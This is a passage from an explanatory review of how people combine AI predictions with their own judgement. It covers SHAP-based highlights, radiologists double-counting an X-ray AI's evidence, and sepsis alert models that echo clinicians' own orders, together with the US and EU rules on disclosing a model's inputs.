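Here m is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs without i, |S| is its size, and g(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over all such sets. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a model uses only a house's size and age, and its average prediction is $180,000. For a particular house, knowing only the size raises the prediction to $200,000, knowing only the age lowers it to $170,000, and knowing both gives $195,000. Size adds $20,000 if it comes first and $25,000 if it comes after age, so its score is the average, +$22,500. Age subtracts $10,000 if it comes first and $5,000 if it comes after size, so its score is −$7,500. The two scores add up to $15,000, the difference between this house's prediction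 and the average prediction.

A large score does not mean that the input will be news to a reviewer. If a model takes $13,000 off a house because it has no fireplace, and people already do the same, then pointing this out won't improve their estimates. Guo and colleagues therefore designed ILIV-SHAP, which marks the inputs through which a prediction adds to what people's own judgements already contain. It keeps SHAP's averaging but replaces the prediction with a measure of its usefulness:

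ILIV-SHAP score of input i = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [V(S and i) − V(S)]

V(S) is how much expected payoff an ideal decision-maker who already had people's unaided judgements would gain by learning what the model would predict from the inputs in S. It is complementary information value applied to a single prediction. The fireplace would have a large SHAP score and an ILIV-SHAP score close to zero.

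Calculating V requires a record of what people decide without help, so Guo and colleagues collected one from a separate group before the main experiment. They then recruited 421 people in the United States. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers labelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and the rating of materials and finish, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", and rescaled their values so that people could not easily interpret them.

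Participants worked with one of two AIs. One used all six features, with noise added to make it less accurate, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. Their average errors were therefore similar, at 14.3% and 14.5%, but the six-feature AI had more information to add to people's judgements. Some participants saw only the prediction, others also saw SHAP scores, and the rest saw SHAP scores with highlights on features whose ILIV-SHAP scores showed an improvement worth at least 25 cents on a participant's bonus.

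| AI | What people saw besides its prediction | Reduction in error, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Six features | SHAP scores and ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) |
| Six features | SHAP scores | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) |
| Six features | Nothing | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) |
| Four features | SHAP scores and ILIV-SHAP highlights | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the prediction. SHAP scores alone, which show how much each input moved the prediction, added nothing. The highlights added about one percentage point.

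Highlights may have made the four-feature AI less helpful. Across all three displays, that AI reduced error by 5.96 points on average. If the three groups were about the same size, the two without highlights must have averaged around 6.3 points, about one point more than the group with them. The experiment had no group that saw randomly chosen highlights, so it can't show whether the choice of feature mattered or whether any highlight would have drawn people's attention to the table. But the poor result with the four-feature AI suggests that highlights are not helpful in themselves.

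Guo and colleagues say they built complementarity into the experiment by disguising two features so that the six-feature AI would have something to add. They present the result as a proof of concept and acknowledge that ILIV-SHAP does not fix SHAP's foundational problems.

In the experiment, the AI had the extra information, and the highlights encouraged people to learn from it. A reviewer who needs to correct a model is in the reverse situation, as were Balakrishnan and colleagues' participants, who had extra information themselves and needed to keep using it. An attribution method has trouble helping there because it can only score the inputs on its list, which may not include a patient's cough. Even when a feature is on the list, its score can be ambiguous. The four-feature AI's table gave Features X and Y an impact of $0 because the AI did not receive them, but a reader could think the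 AI had received both and given them no weight. A sentence stating which inputs the AI received would have been clearer.

*ComplLLM* (2026) extends the approach to text. It trains a language model to pick out information that would add to the decisions people or other systems have already made. This could be useful when the evidence is written notes instead of a short table of features.

### From forecasting tasks to real reviews

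Field experiments give some evidence that people's extra knowledge is valuable outside the laboratory too. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises one by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at a US car-parts chain. Letting staff adjust the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. Human judgement probably added more for products with little sales history because the algorithm had less data on them.

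This seems to conflict with Feddersen's result, in which people who adjusted the components of a forecast did worst. The most likely explanation is that the chain's staff knew their products, while Feddersen's participants had to adjust unfamiliar quantities without adequate training. The two studies also measured different things. Forecast accuracy only partly predicted profit in the car-parts experiment, so better forecasts in the laboratory might not lead directly to better business decisions.

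In another field experiment, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people and algorithms evaluate loan applications together, varying how much information the people had and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. People and algorithms together did better than either alone in all four combinations, so evaluators could add something without seeing the rationale. They added most when they noticed inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations and used these to override it. A list of inputs would not obviously help them notice such inconsistencies, which is a different task from supplying a missing fact like Feature B.

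Private information at work is also rarely a number. Holstein and colleagues gave participants exact values for every missing feature, but a teacher's sense that a student is struggling has no such value. They cite research in which experts who had to write down their criteria switched to ones that were easier to express but less reliable. An instruction to "adjust only for what the model lacks" might have the same effect if it required reviewers to justify every adjustment in writing. Reminders about missing information could also strengthen people's biases. For example, a doctor may be worse at reading the emotional state of a patient from a different background, and a prompt to consider that state would give any misreading more influence.

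Some evidence suggests that people can still use vaguer knowledge to improve decisions. Flicker (2025), also in the special issue, asked people for forecasts in eight experiments, some of which gave them private information through images and sounds. A statistical method then corrected the forecasts for bias and turned them into order quantities. This worked better than letting people place the orders themselves, and better than the benchmark algorithms. People did not have to describe what they had seen or heard, or decide how much weight to give it.

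The biggest obstacle to applying the demand results more widely is probably the advice to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information. That was good advice in that task because the algorithm used Feature A perfectly, so participants who second-guessed its use of Feature A could only make things worse. But an AI that reads X-rays sometimes misreads them. A radiologist who adjusted only for the patient's notes would leave those errors uncorrected, although catching them is part of her job. She also has to use her own reading of the image, and knowing that the AI used only the X-ray doesn't tell her how much of that reading its prediction already reflects. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied faced this harder problem.

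## Why did radiologists double-count although they knew what the AI had seen?

The radiologists probably double-counted because they had looked at the same X-ray as the AI and couldn't tell how much of its prediction came from things they had already noticed. The experiment gives the most detailed evidence so far on how experts combine an AI's judgement with their own. It also shows that someone can give an AI too little weight and still count part of its evidence twice.

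### The experiment

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. Between them, the radiologists diagnosed 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. Along with the X-ray, the researchers showed them CheXpert's predictions, the clinical history, both or neither. Some histories described the patient's symptoms and the treating doctor's suspicions, while in others the notes were just the word "Trauma".

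The radiologists used a slider to rate how likely each condition was. Unless they had ruled the condition out, they also decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings that CheXpert predicts: an opacity in the lungs, and an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest.

The experiment had three versions because each design had a weakness. In one, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each of the four combinations, and never saw the same patient twice. Memory therefore couldn't affect their readings, but this version couldn't show how a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient changed with the AI. In another, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 radiologists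 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Memory of the AI's predictions couldn't affect their first readings, but a second look might have changed their minds even without the AI.

Before they started, participants read that the AI used only the X-ray, saw figures on its accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. They also had to correctly answer a true-or-false question about whether the AI used both the X-ray and the clinical history. Someone could have passed by guessing, but of the 104 participants who later commented on the AI, only 2 appeared not to understand it.

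Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, to read every X-ray along with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the specialists.

### More agreement with the AI, but no more accuracy

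The researchers compared accuracy using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own probabilities scored 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

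Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by about 18%, but it did not bring the radiologists closer to the specialists' answers. With only the X-ray, their probabilities differed from those answers by 22.6 percentage points on average, counting each answer as 0% or 100%. Clinical history reduced this error by 0.9 points, or 4%. AI predictions increased it by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and made the radiologists about 4% slower.

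This average combines effects in opposite directions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when they fell in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with the predictions, while those who had been confident that a condition was absent did worse. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked at which radiologists benefited from the AI. Across all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions, yes-or-no accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among those with similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more. These associations suggest that using an AI well depends partly on how well radiologists judge their own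 accuracy, but they don't show that teaching this skill would help.

An ideal decision-maker would never do worse on average with extra information, whatever the AI predicted. The radiologists did worse when they saw uncertain predictions, so they were using those predictions wrongly.

### An equation for combining two opinions

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues described each radiologist's final opinion with an equation. It uses the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below it. Logarithms turn the multiplication of odds into addition:

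log-odds after seeing the AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds from own reading

The log-odds from the radiologist's own reading come from the probability they gave for the same patient without the AI. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between how common such a prediction is among patients with the condition and how common it is among patients without it. The weights b and d would both be 1 for an ideal decision-maker. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If b is larger than d, they call it automation bias.

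The correct way to calculate the AI's evidence is to compare only patients about whom the radiologist had already formed the same opinion, which isolates what the AI adds. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between their own information and the AI's gives the prediction the weight it would have for someone who had never seen the X-ray, and so double-counts the information they share.

The researchers could not observe what a radiologist had noticed in an image, so they trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' answer from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided probabilities. They used this model to estimate what the AI added. This works only if those probabilities capture everything the radiologist's reading had in common with the AI's. If a radiologist noticed something that their probabilities do not reflect, the estimate could be wrong.

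They then fitted three versions of the equation to the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI:

| How the equation treats the overlap | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allows for it, looking at one condition at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allows for it, looking at all conditions together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The misfit is a statistic that grows when an equation's errors follow a pattern they should not follow if the equation were right. The version that ignores the overlap fitted far better than the other two, by a margin very unlikely to arise by chance. The radiologists are therefore best described as double-counting and also giving the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were all new.

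The radiologists may still have made some allowance for the overlap. The researchers compared ignoring it completely with correcting for it, but did not test whether radiologists corrected for only part of it, say a third.

### How the two mistakes combine

The doctor in the earlier example should stay at 40% when the AI reports 80% from a scan she has already taken into account. She would reach 73% if she gave the AI's prediction full weight, and 50% with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

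So underweighting the AI can limit the damage from double-counting. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how much. In their model, a person who ignores the overlap gives the AI's evidence a weight β, and a fraction λ of that evidence is already known to the person. A weak AI can lower the person's average accuracy only if

λ > 1 − β/2

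At full weight, this happens once the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence, and at a weight of 0.26, once they have more than 87% of it. Telling people to trust an AI more could therefore backfire if they are double-counting. In this model, an AI at least as capable as the person never lowers average accuracy. That fits the radiology results, where the AI was better than most participants and did no harm on average, though individual predictions can still mislead.

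Underweighting the AI's answers lowers accuracy when the AI has a lot to add. Kong and colleagues analysed data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a chatbot. The chatbots raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, although the workers gave the chatbots' answers only about 0.29 of the ideal weight. Workers who had GPT-4o, the stronger of the two chatbots, were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone. The workers had little to double-count, since the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker chatbot.

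### Why uncertain predictions did harm

Underweighting alone could not have made the AI harmful, only less helpful to the radiologists. Suppose a radiologist correctly works out what the AI adds but adjusts her assessment only part of the way she should. If that partial adjustment is enough to change her decision, the full adjustment would have changed it too. So she changes only decisions that an ideal decision-maker would also have changed.

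Double-counting can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition, which is close to the actual figure for the two main findings. A radiologist sees a suspicious patch on the X-ray and puts the chance at 40%. The AI then predicts 30%. To someone who had not seen the X-ray, this would be evidence for the condition, because it is twice the usual rate. But if the AI usually predicts about 50% for images that look this suspicious to her, 30% is lower than she should have expected. It is therefore evidence against the condition, and she should lower her estimate below 40%. If she ignores the overlap, she will instead raise it to about 46%, even if she gives the AI's prediction a weight of only 0.26.

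The radiologists' probabilities show this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, while an ideal decision-maker would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what double-counting would do to each one:

| Effect of double-counting on the reading | Share of readings | Actual change in error with the AI | Change for an ideal decision-maker |
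|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than ideal | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Weighted by their shares, the actual changes average out to an increase in error of about 0.2 points, so large gains on some patients could disappear from the average. The ideal decision-maker's error would have fallen by nearly 8 points. Part of that improvement probably doesn't come from the AI, because the ideal decision-maker also corrects for each radiologist's habit of giving probabilities that are too high or too low.

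The argument that underweighting can't do harm assumes that d is exactly 1. Agarwal and colleagues prove in an appendix that a person who gives their own reading the wrong weight can make worse decisions with an AI, even without double-counting. That probably didn't happen here. In the versions of the equation that allow for the overlap, d was 1.00 and 1.02, and the version covering all conditions predicted that the AI would help at every level of the AI's predictions.

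Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and the AI helped them most in these cases. This counts against another possible explanation for double-counting, that radiologists fear being sued over a missed diagnosis and so raise their probabilities when the AI's is higher but ignore it when it is lower.

### Why knowing the input was not enough

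The experiment shows that knowing the AI used only the X-ray did not prevent radiologists from double-counting. All the participants knew this, so the experiment did not compare telling people with not telling them. Radiologists who didn't know might have double-counted even more.

In the product-demand experiments, participants could safely leave Feature A to the algorithm. A radiologist can't safely leave the X-ray to the AI, because her own reading of it would go unused, and if she ignored the AI, she would lose whatever it noticed and she did not. To use both readings, she needs to know how much they rely on the same features of the image, and a statement about the AI's inputs doesn't include that information.

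The results confirm that the radiologists' readings overlapped with the AI's. Among patients for whom the specialists gave the same answer, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities when the AI's prediction was higher, so some images evidently misled both. But the overlap was incomplete, and it is only roughly true that the AI used the same X-ray. CheXpert works from a 320-by-320-pixel version, while the radiologists had a high-resolution image that they could enlarge.

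The training did not give participants a way to estimate the overlap either. They learned how accurate the AI was overall and saw examples of its predictions, but they couldn't work out from this how often it was right when it disagreed with them. The researchers also didn't warn them about counting the image twice, though participants would not have known how much to adjust from a warning alone.

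Radiologists cannot learn one standard adjustment for the overlap, because its size varies between tasks. Kong and colleagues estimated that it was about 20% for mathematics questions, 4% for physics and close to zero for moral reasoning. They also rejected the possibility that their workers ignored the overlap completely, but they could not tell from their data how much of it the workers noticed. They suggest applying their method to the radiology experiment, which recorded all the data the method requires.

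Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's effect was about the same whether or not radiologists had the clinical history. If the shared image is the problem, the history might be expected to help radiologists use the AI better, since they then know of something specific that it lacks. But the estimate of this difference is too imprecise to be conclusive, because its margin of error is about as large as the benefit of the history.

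Experience might teach radiologists to allow for the overlap even when instructions don't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Rates of agreement can't show which happened, or whether anyone became better at allowing for the overlap.

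### How far the results can be trusted

The specialists' consensus could be wrong, and using it as the standard may also have affected the results, because the specialists had read the clinical history and radiologists who read the same notes had an advantage in matching the consensus. Agarwal and colleagues reply that patients are likely to benefit from diagnoses closer to the joint opinion of several experts. Follow-up tests would not be a fairer standard, because doctors order them mainly for patients they already suspect are ill.

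The researchers also repeated the analysis with other standards, one of which was the average opinion of the other participants who had read the case without the AI. By that standard, the AI was better than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists instead of 78%, and its predictions increased their errors by 0.8 to 1.9 points. This standard is probably unfair to the AI, since it treats mistakes that unaided radiologists share as correct answers. When the researchers used the specialists' average probability without rounding it to yes or no, the AI reduced errors by 0.6 points. The AI's average effect could therefore be a small benefit or a small harm. Agarwal and colleagues report that uncertain predictions were harmful under every standard they tried.

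The researchers registered their experiment in advance but not the comparison between versions of the equation, which left more room for choices that happened to favour one answer. However, the version that ignores the overlap also fitted best when they included all the conditions with AI predictions and when they used a different statistical method.

The finding that radiologists undervalue the AI relative to themselves is less secure. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for being habitually too high or too low before estimating the weights, the weight on the AI (b) rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologists' own assessment (d) fell to 0.64. That left little automation neglect, although both weights were well below 1. The version of the model with double-counting still fitted best.

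CheXpert is also an old model, dating from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues, who first released their study in 2023, point out that it resembles later commercial products. A newer model would probably be more accurate, but this wouldn't necessarily reduce double-counting. Amin and colleagues show that if a better AI only draws more evidence from the same pool, the fraction of its evidence that a person already has stays about the same. To reduce that fraction, developers would have to train the AI to find what radiologists tend to miss. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative AI, which can also give reasons and answer questions.

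### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

Since the radiologists gained so little from seeing the predictions, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The choice could depend on what the AI predicted. A radiologist's time cost $10 per patient, and they varied the assumed cost of a missed diagnosis.

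For lung opacities, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51% of them, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Predictions that a condition was very unlikely helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better. Radiologists did better without the AI when its prediction was uncertain, so a radiologist with the AI was rarely the best choice. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, dividing the cases this way would reduce errors and save about $4.90 per patient.

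This conclusion comes directly from the radiologists' measured performance, so it would hold even if the equation were wrong. But it depends on how they use the AI. An ideal decision-maker would handle many more cases than the radiologists should, and would see the AI's prediction in all of them. Better training could therefore change the conclusion.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a partly different result for fact-checking. The best policy was also to let the AI decide when it was confident and give uncertain cases to people, but to show them the AI's prediction, though this added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and less because they distrusted the AI.

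Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the radiology study, has since called for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol that RSNA publicised. The experiment supports trying this, but it did not test such a system in use. The researchers considered one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several, and the AI may be confident about some and uncertain about others. Radiologists might also read differently if they received only the cases on which the AI was uncertain, because they could infer that these cases were difficult and so learn something about the prediction without seeing it.

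## What do clinicians need to know about a clinical model's inputs?

Clinicians need to know whether a model's inputs include their own decisions. The radiologists and the AI used the same X-ray, but nothing the radiologists did had changed the image. Many hospital risk models use data that exist only because a clinician was already worried, such as a test order, a prescription or a remark in the notes. An alert based on these data may reflect a doctor's own suspicion but look to her like a second opinion.

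Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call data clinician-initiated when it reflects a doctor's judgement about a particular patient. An order for an unusual blood test is clinician-initiated, but the test result isn't, because it measures the patient's body. Routine orders don't count either, since nobody chose them for that patient.

A doctor's decision to order a lab test can be more informative than the result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite research in which patients with normal white blood cell counts from tests taken at unusual times had worse three-year survival, on average, than patients with abnormal counts. Someone had probably been worried enough to order the tests at those times. A model can therefore predict well by learning to detect doctors' concern about a patient.

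### How an alert can repeat a doctor's suspicion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software to warn staff of possible cases. Suppose a model uses the medical record, including orders for tests and drugs, to recalculate each patient's sepsis risk score every 20 minutes. It sends an alert when the score reaches 6.

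1. A doctor examines a patient who is feverish and confused after surgery. She puts the chance of sepsis at 30% and orders blood cultures, antibiotics and a test for lactate, which often rises in sepsis.
2. The orders enter the record. In the model's training data, patients with such orders often turned out to have sepsis, so the score goes from 4 to 8 and an alert appears.
3. The doctor knows that alerts are four times as common in patients with sepsis as in other patients. She multiplies her odds of 3 to 7 by 4 and now puts the chance at 63%. But she has learned nothing new about the patient, so the right answer is still 30%.
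4. The lactate result is normal. If normal results are half as common in patients with sepsis, her estimate should fall from 30% to 18%. Because she counted the alert, it falls from 63% to 46%.
5. The score may stay high, because the model still has the order as an input. If the doctor responds by ordering more drugs, it may rise further.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn about the fourth and fifth steps. A doctor who has ruled out a condition may see that the model still rates the patient as high-risk and depart from her normal practice to find out why.

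In this example the doctor should give the alert no weight, even if the model's alerts are accurate across the hospital. The alert would have been useful if the score had risen because of a drop in blood pressure that she hadn't seen, but she can't tell from the score which of these happened. The alert could also help a colleague who has just come on duty and doesn't know that anyone suspects sepsis. But if the colleague then finds the orders in the record and treats them as further evidence, she too counts the same evidence twice.

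### How much accuracy comes from clinicians' actions?

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models on billing records from 42.9 million US hospital admissions. The records showed, for example, that staff had cultured a patient's blood on the first day, but not the result. The models also had demographic details and information from admission. The researchers compared these models with published ones that used full medical records, including test results, vital signs and notes.

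| Outcome | AUC without results, vital signs or notes | AUC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the billing models achieved 78% to 89% of the full-record models' advantage over guessing. This overstates what clinicians' actions contributed, because demographic and provider details alone captured most of the signal. The two sets of models also covered different patients and hospitals. The comparison shows that a model could perform this well without results, but it doesn't show whether the full-record models used them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose the billing models' scores as a benchmark that a model should beat before anyone claims it can guide doctors' decisions.

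A more direct test is to check the predictions a model made before clinicians acted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this with the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a medical-records system that many US hospitals use. The model's inputs included antibiotics. The researchers studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

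| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model was no better than guessing. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the same rate as among all patients. Developers usually test such models on predictions made before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had already placed at least one of the orders by then, so the usual test credits a model for warnings that came too late to inform them.

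Some of the fall occurred because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51). The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so perhaps more than half of that decline came from having less data. Whatever the cause, Epic's model was little help to a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

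An Epic spokesperson replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had reported benefits to patients from the same model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Michigan result, because an alert that contains no new information could still remind busy staff to give antibiotics already ordered.

### Does the newer version do better?

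Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays in four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system. So a sepsis model doesn't have to be circular, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

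The definition of sepsis may have made the newer model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Because hospital staff saw the alerts, an alert could prompt the orders that later led the researchers to count it as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that sepsis rates didn't change after the new model arrived.

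In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They studied 198,494 visits and stays in a Massachusetts health system and concluded that accuracy was not significantly lower for predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their results are more mixed. Their main definition dated sepsis from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic order, so excluding predictions made after those orders removed few of them and could hardly have lowered accuracy. Under a second definition, based on vital signs and organ function, accuracy fell only slightly, which is better evidence for the model.

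But when the researchers kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUC under the main definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which tends to rise when the condition is more common among the patients compared, also rose. The remaining patients were therefore probably sicker overall and harder to tell apart, so the model's reliance on the order may not explain the whole fall.

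A warning that comes before the formal onset of sepsis can still come after clinicians would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that many models learn to predict, so a warning 4 hours before that point would have come 3 hours late.

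### Models that read clinical notes

Language models can use doctors' written opinions as well as their orders. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which patients would go home the day after spinal surgery. For patients who did, the model received only notes from the day of the operation. Feature attributions showed that it relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "tomorrow", which appear in phrases like "anticipate discharge tomorrow". Its predictions partly repeated plans the surgical team had already made.

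*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) recommends checking that staff wrote every note before the time of the prediction. This check is necessary, but telltale words remained even after Cho and colleagues had filtered notes by time. They then masked those words in the training data and retrained the model. The retrained model was more cautious and its probabilities were more accurate, but it identified fewer of the patients who went home the next day. Some of the masked words probably reflected sound clinical judgement, which is useful to a hospital manager planning beds even if the surgeon already knows it.

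The sepsis system COMPOSER-LLM deliberately uses suspicion recorded in the notes (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). It starts with a model that calculates a risk score from data such as vital signs and test results. When the score is in an uncertain range, a language model searches the notes for symptoms. The system then sends an alert only if sepsis ranks among the five most likely explanations and the language model finds a "suspicion of bacterial infection". In tests on past patients, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 23% to 53%, while the share of sepsis cases caught stayed at about 72%.

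Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but some of the improvement may come from alerting staff about patients whose doctors were already concerned. Two physicians reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that bacterial infection had been suspected in 31 of them. Shashikumar and colleagues think this suggests that even the false alarms would be useful. But if the treating doctor had already written down that suspicion, she would have learned little from the alert. The researchers ran the system without showing alerts to staff, so the study couldn't measure what doctors would have learned from them.

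One system's designers planned to send its alerts to nurses, who may not have read the doctor's notes. An early-warning system called CONCERN instead uses patterns in nurses' activity to warn the whole care team. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the protocol for a trial of the system, explains that nurses often notice subtle changes before vital signs worsen, and then check on the patient and write notes more often. A physician who hasn't spoken to the nurse learns something from the warning, while the nurse mostly sees her own concern. Whether an input is private or shared information therefore depends on who reads the alert.

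### What disclosure rules require

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software's purpose includes letting a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The guidance recommends stating the software's required inputs, intended use and patient population, and describing in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. National Law Review reports that, under the guidance, the software should also give the professional relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown.

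This condition may not help with sepsis alerts. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA thinks software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review. The agency hasn't defined "time-critical", but sepsis would probably qualify. Makers of sepsis alerts would then have to meet the rules for medical devices instead of relying on the exemption.

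A separate US rule from the federal health IT office (ONC, 2024) requires developers of certified medical-records software to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these include the tool's output, intended use, training data and use of demographic, social and health-status data. Users must be able to access a plain-language description through the software. In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements, which ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls AI "model card" requirements. One reason the office gave, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, was that they had not been shown to be clinically useful.

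Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that cover their purpose, accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, specifications for their input data. Under Article 14, they must be designed so that people can understand those limitations, interpret the output and override it. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses one to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

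These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Software that triages emergency patients is in the first group, and the original Act put medical devices in the second. The amendments also include a relief mechanism for particular sectors, discussed in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), that could affect medical software.

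### Would a list of inputs reveal the overlap?

A doctor could learn from a list of inputs that overlap is possible, but not whether it affected a particular patient's score. According to Dutta and colleagues, the inputs to Epic's newer model include diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. A doctor who knew this could infer that her prescription might affect the score, but not whether it had raised the score from 4 to 8 or made no difference.

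The category "laboratory values" also includes information about which tests were ordered, because a value exists only if someone ordered the test. The newer model can process records with missing values, so it could learn from whether a doctor ordered a test, even if its developer lists only the result as an input.

The list of inputs is the same for every patient, while its overlap with what the doctor already knows changes with each order and each reader. The patient-specific information that the FDA recommends is closer to what a doctor needs. But if the screen shows "antibiotics ordered" among the reasons for a high score, without noting that she ordered them after forming her own suspicion, she may count that suspicion twice.

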